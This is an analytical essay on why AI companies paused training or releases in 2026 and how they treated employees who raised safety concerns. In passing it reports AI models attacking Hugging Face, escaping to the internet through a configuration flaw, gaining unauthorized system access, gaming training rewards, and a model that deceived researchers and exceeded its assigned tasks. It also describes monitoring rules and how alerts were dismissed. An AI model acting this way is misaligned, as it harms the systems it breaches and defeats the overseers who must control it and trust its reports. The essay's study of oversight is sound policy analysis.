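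The largest gap in the evidence is the number of objections that companies quietly accepted. An engineer who persuades her manager to postpone a release for two weeks has no reason to call a newspaper. Suppose a developer dismisses three critics in a year. Press coverage would look much the same whether employees had raised 30 objections to its products and schedules that year or 3,000, but the first would mean one dismissal for every ten objections and the second one for every thousand.

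The House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups. An honest answer could add to the number of known dismissals, but only the company's records could show how many employees objected and kept their jobs.

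## Why have AI developers sometimes delayed a model when safety was questioned?

The resource-dependence argument predicts that a company will usually refuse to halt a practice it depends on. OpenAI's executives did refuse when two employees asked for better monitoring of its models during testing. But in the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models and then gave up a planned release. Anthropic stopped part of its training, and Meta said it had delayed a model.

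### What the companies halted

After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to earn a reward, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI announced this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On August 7, it had said it would slow work on Astra, its next flagship model, because Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing its own model for that reason. OpenAI restarted the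 large run on August 28, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), and launched Astra in early September.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause would therefore have started on September 20, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to September 2. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. Some found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, so the company repaired the flaws and barred internet access while training its frontier models.

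OpenAI had also planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, who oversees OpenAI's safety systems, said the model had regressed in two respects and was not ready (etnet, *OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

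Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

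Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful.

| Company | What it halted | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | An attack by its agents, and signs of Astra's hacking ability |
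| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The same |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's escape to the internet |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, but GPT-6.2 followed on November 17 | Internal tests |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Unauthorized access by its models |
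| Meta | A Muse model | Not known | Safety and security concerns |

### How much they gave up

None of the companies is known to have cancelled a flagship training run, which would be the most damaging demand for a developer to meet. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and its September pause was shorter, while Epoch AI estimates that a lead in capability typically lasts about seven weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during August.

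OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was in practice a delay. OpenAI had planned to release the model sometime in October, so customers got its replacement 17 to 47 days late. If the new model would have added 10% to a run rate of $70 billion, as the earlier estimates assumed, the delay cost OpenAI about $0.3 billion to $0.9 billion. The true figure could be higher, because Gangwar reports that GPT-6.1 was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI was already selling good substitutes, having launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month.

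The safeguards may cost more than the pauses, because monitoring continues to use computing capacity after a pause ends. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing capacity as running the models it monitors.

The delays fit fairly well with the ranking of what employees might criticize. Developers lost a few weeks, which they could absorb, and kept the training runs. They still gave up more than one would expect from the resource-dependence argument, since managers in a race usually resist even a short delay.

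### Was exposure already too expensive?

Near and Miceli allowed that a company might stop a practice it depends on if it expected exposure to hurt it more than stopping would. By August, OpenAI could not hide the danger because the attack on Hugging Face was public and lawmakers were paying attention, and another attack would have hurt the company much more than the first.

The August pause looks cheap by comparison. If it delayed a release by two weeks, it cost about $0.27 billion on the earlier assumptions. A 1% fall in the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September would be $14 billion, so the pause would have paid for itself if it made such a fall about two percentage points less likely. Bloomberg reported that by November OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. But OpenAI had also postponed its stock market listing by then, so outsiders can't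 tell how much of the drop, if any, the incidents caused.

However, fear of exposure can't easily explain what Anthropic did earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun to game its training rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The public didn't know about these faults, and the incidents that made Anthropic's testing a news story became public only in July.

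Commercial self-interest may explain Anthropic's earlier decisions better. A model that learns to cheat for rewards is both more dangerous and a worse product, because customers want the work done. The same applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI said fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to the user. A business that pays for an assistant cares about both. When a safety problem is also a product defect, the company depends much less on releasing the product as it is.

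This can't explain the delay to GPT-6 Astra in August, because security firms would pay for a model that can hack. OpenAI's written rules required stronger safeguards before it released models with dangerous capabilities. It may have followed them out of conviction, or because breaking a published rule just after the attack would have looked terrible.

### Did test results persuade managers where employees had not?

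OpenAI later made roughly the change that its executives had refused when two employees requested it. In August the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, and then made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluation of that kind with its stronger models. Its dependence on a quick release can't have fallen much in the months between, since it was still competing with Anthropic, but by then the danger had become real.

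A test result is harder to dispute than an employee's prediction, and managers can act on it without admitting that a subordinate was right and they were wrong. But the attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI proof and bad publicity at the same time, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence for the effect of proof, because OpenAI found the problems in its own tests. Still, the company had disclosed another escape only days before, and its managers knew reporters were watching.

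OpenAI has since made some of these decisions less dependent on anyone's courage. If its monitoring system raises the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the run. Roger Boisjoly had to persuade managers at Morton Thiokol that it was dangerous to launch, whereas under OpenAI's rule anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alert is wrong. The rule also leaves managers with no critic to blame for the interruption. But it applies to activity inside the company, and executives still decide when to release a model.

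People can also overrule a test. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long. Anthropic didn't say why, but the reviewers may have been overworked, since the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them.

### Slowing down together

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the danger that AI could soon speed up its own development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI research. They said they had not simply asked their employers to slow down because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to do so alone.

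The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter.

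OpenAI and Anthropic both supported developing ways to pace AI progress. OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace it, and that it hoped to help the US government develop the means (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the employees' open letter (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In its August 31 post, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate pacing "as soon as possible".

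A company has reason to prefer a delay that its rivals share to slowing down alone. Suppose that half of the revenue from a new model would come from customers who leave a rival. If the developer delays by a month on its own, it loses the whole $0.58 billion in the earlier example. If its rivals delay too, those customers have no better model to switch to, and the loss is about $0.29 billion. The developer also keeps its position relative to its rivals, and one that is ahead might welcome an agreement that stops others from catching up.

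Supporting the letter required even less of the companies, because nobody who signed it asked for any model to be delayed. The signers asked for tools that governments could use later if a slowdown became necessary. The companies' support is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to an employee who wanted next month's release postponed.

Altman went somewhat further in September, when he told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals (The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026)). By then some employees at the leading companies were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. The Irish Times reports that the companies hesitated because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, they feared that an agreement might break competition law, and Chinese developers could overtake them.

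OpenAI and Anthropic each acted alone, so the wish to slow down together doesn't explain their pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were good enough. Anthropic had probably already stopped its higher-risk training by then, since that pause followed the July incidents and lasted several weeks, but it only said so at the end of August. The two companies seem to have paused at about the same time without arranging it.

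### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while less careful rivals carried on. The revised policy instead has a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "no hard commitments", and regular risk reports (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

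The resource-dependence argument predicts a change like this. An open-ended pause would have deprived Anthropic of its next models, which it could hardly replace, and the promise to pause was most likely to apply when those models were most valuable. By dropping the promise in advance, the company avoided a choice between breaking its word and falling behind its rivals. However, the old policy had allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments, and the argument about less careful rivals could be right. A company can sincerely believe such an argument and also benefit from it, and an outsider could not tell from the revision which mattered more.

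Seven months later, in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. This is largely consistent with the company's position in February, when it declined to promise that it would stop alone, because Amodei was asking all developers to slow down together. The pauses in between lasted a few weeks each, and Anthropic could end them whenever it judged that its safeguards were ready.

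### What happened to the people who raised concerns

There seem to be no reports of a company punishing anyone for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Punishment would have been strange, because senior executives signed it too. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, and others may have been unsure that their employer's approval would last.

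The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had all signed under their own names. KJZZ reports that Wang had coined the term "pacing" for this kind of slowdown. But safety researchers probably signed at a much higher rate than other staff, so one would expect most dismissed safety researchers to have signed, whatever the reason for their dismissal.

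OpenAI dismissed the three on October 1, the day it resumed training after its September pause. The date may be a coincidence, since the leak inquiry had its own timetable. Still, the episode shows that a company can stop its most important work for safety and, when the pause ends, dismiss people who had been pressing it to be safer. In a memo to staff, a research leader endorsed the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". If that is untrue, OpenAI accepted at least some of the criticism and punished the critics anyway.

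Near and Miceli treated halting a practice and punishing the critic as separate decisions, and a halt might not protect her. Managers who stop a training run because of a test result owe nothing to the employee who warned them earlier. A halt also disrupts the work of colleagues, who may blame her. But once the company has stopped, she has nothing left to campaign for, and punishing her would no longer protect the release.

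Korbak's case suggests that managers' tolerance can change quickly. Thezvi reports that not long before Korbak was dismissed, he wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. At that point, someone could have cited him as evidence against retaliation at OpenAI.

In their accounts of the pauses, the companies describe incidents, tests and new safeguards but hardly mention who had asked for them. Jain is an exception, but it was her job to judge whether GPT-6.1 Astra was ready, and the company agreed with her. The two employees who had emailed about monitoring turned out to be right. They have stayed anonymous, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI has since promoted them, ignored them or eased them out.
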